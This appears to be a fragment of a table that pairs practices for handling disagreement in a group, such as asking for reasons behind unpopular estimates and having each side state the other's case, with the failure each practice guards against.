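| When someone gives an unpopular estimate, ask for the reasons before judging the person | People keep the view but stop mentioning it |
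| Give your own impression first, then the figure you would act on and whom you are following | One admired person's opinion passes for ten |
| Ask what people believed before they joined the group | A group mistakes its recruitment for evidence |
| Let people restate a point once or twice | A clumsy first version hides a good objection |
| Accept a correct point even if it's curt or incomplete | Rules about manners protect mistakes |
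| Ask someone to argue against the group's estimate | Friends let each other's errors pass |
| Describe a person's view instead of labeling them | Changing an opinion feels like changing sides |
| Ask about interests when you have to rely on someone's word, and ask your allies too | Bias goes unnoticed, or talk of motives replaces the argument |
| Stop when each side can state the other's case and say what would change its own mind | People take an honest disagreement for stupidity or lying |
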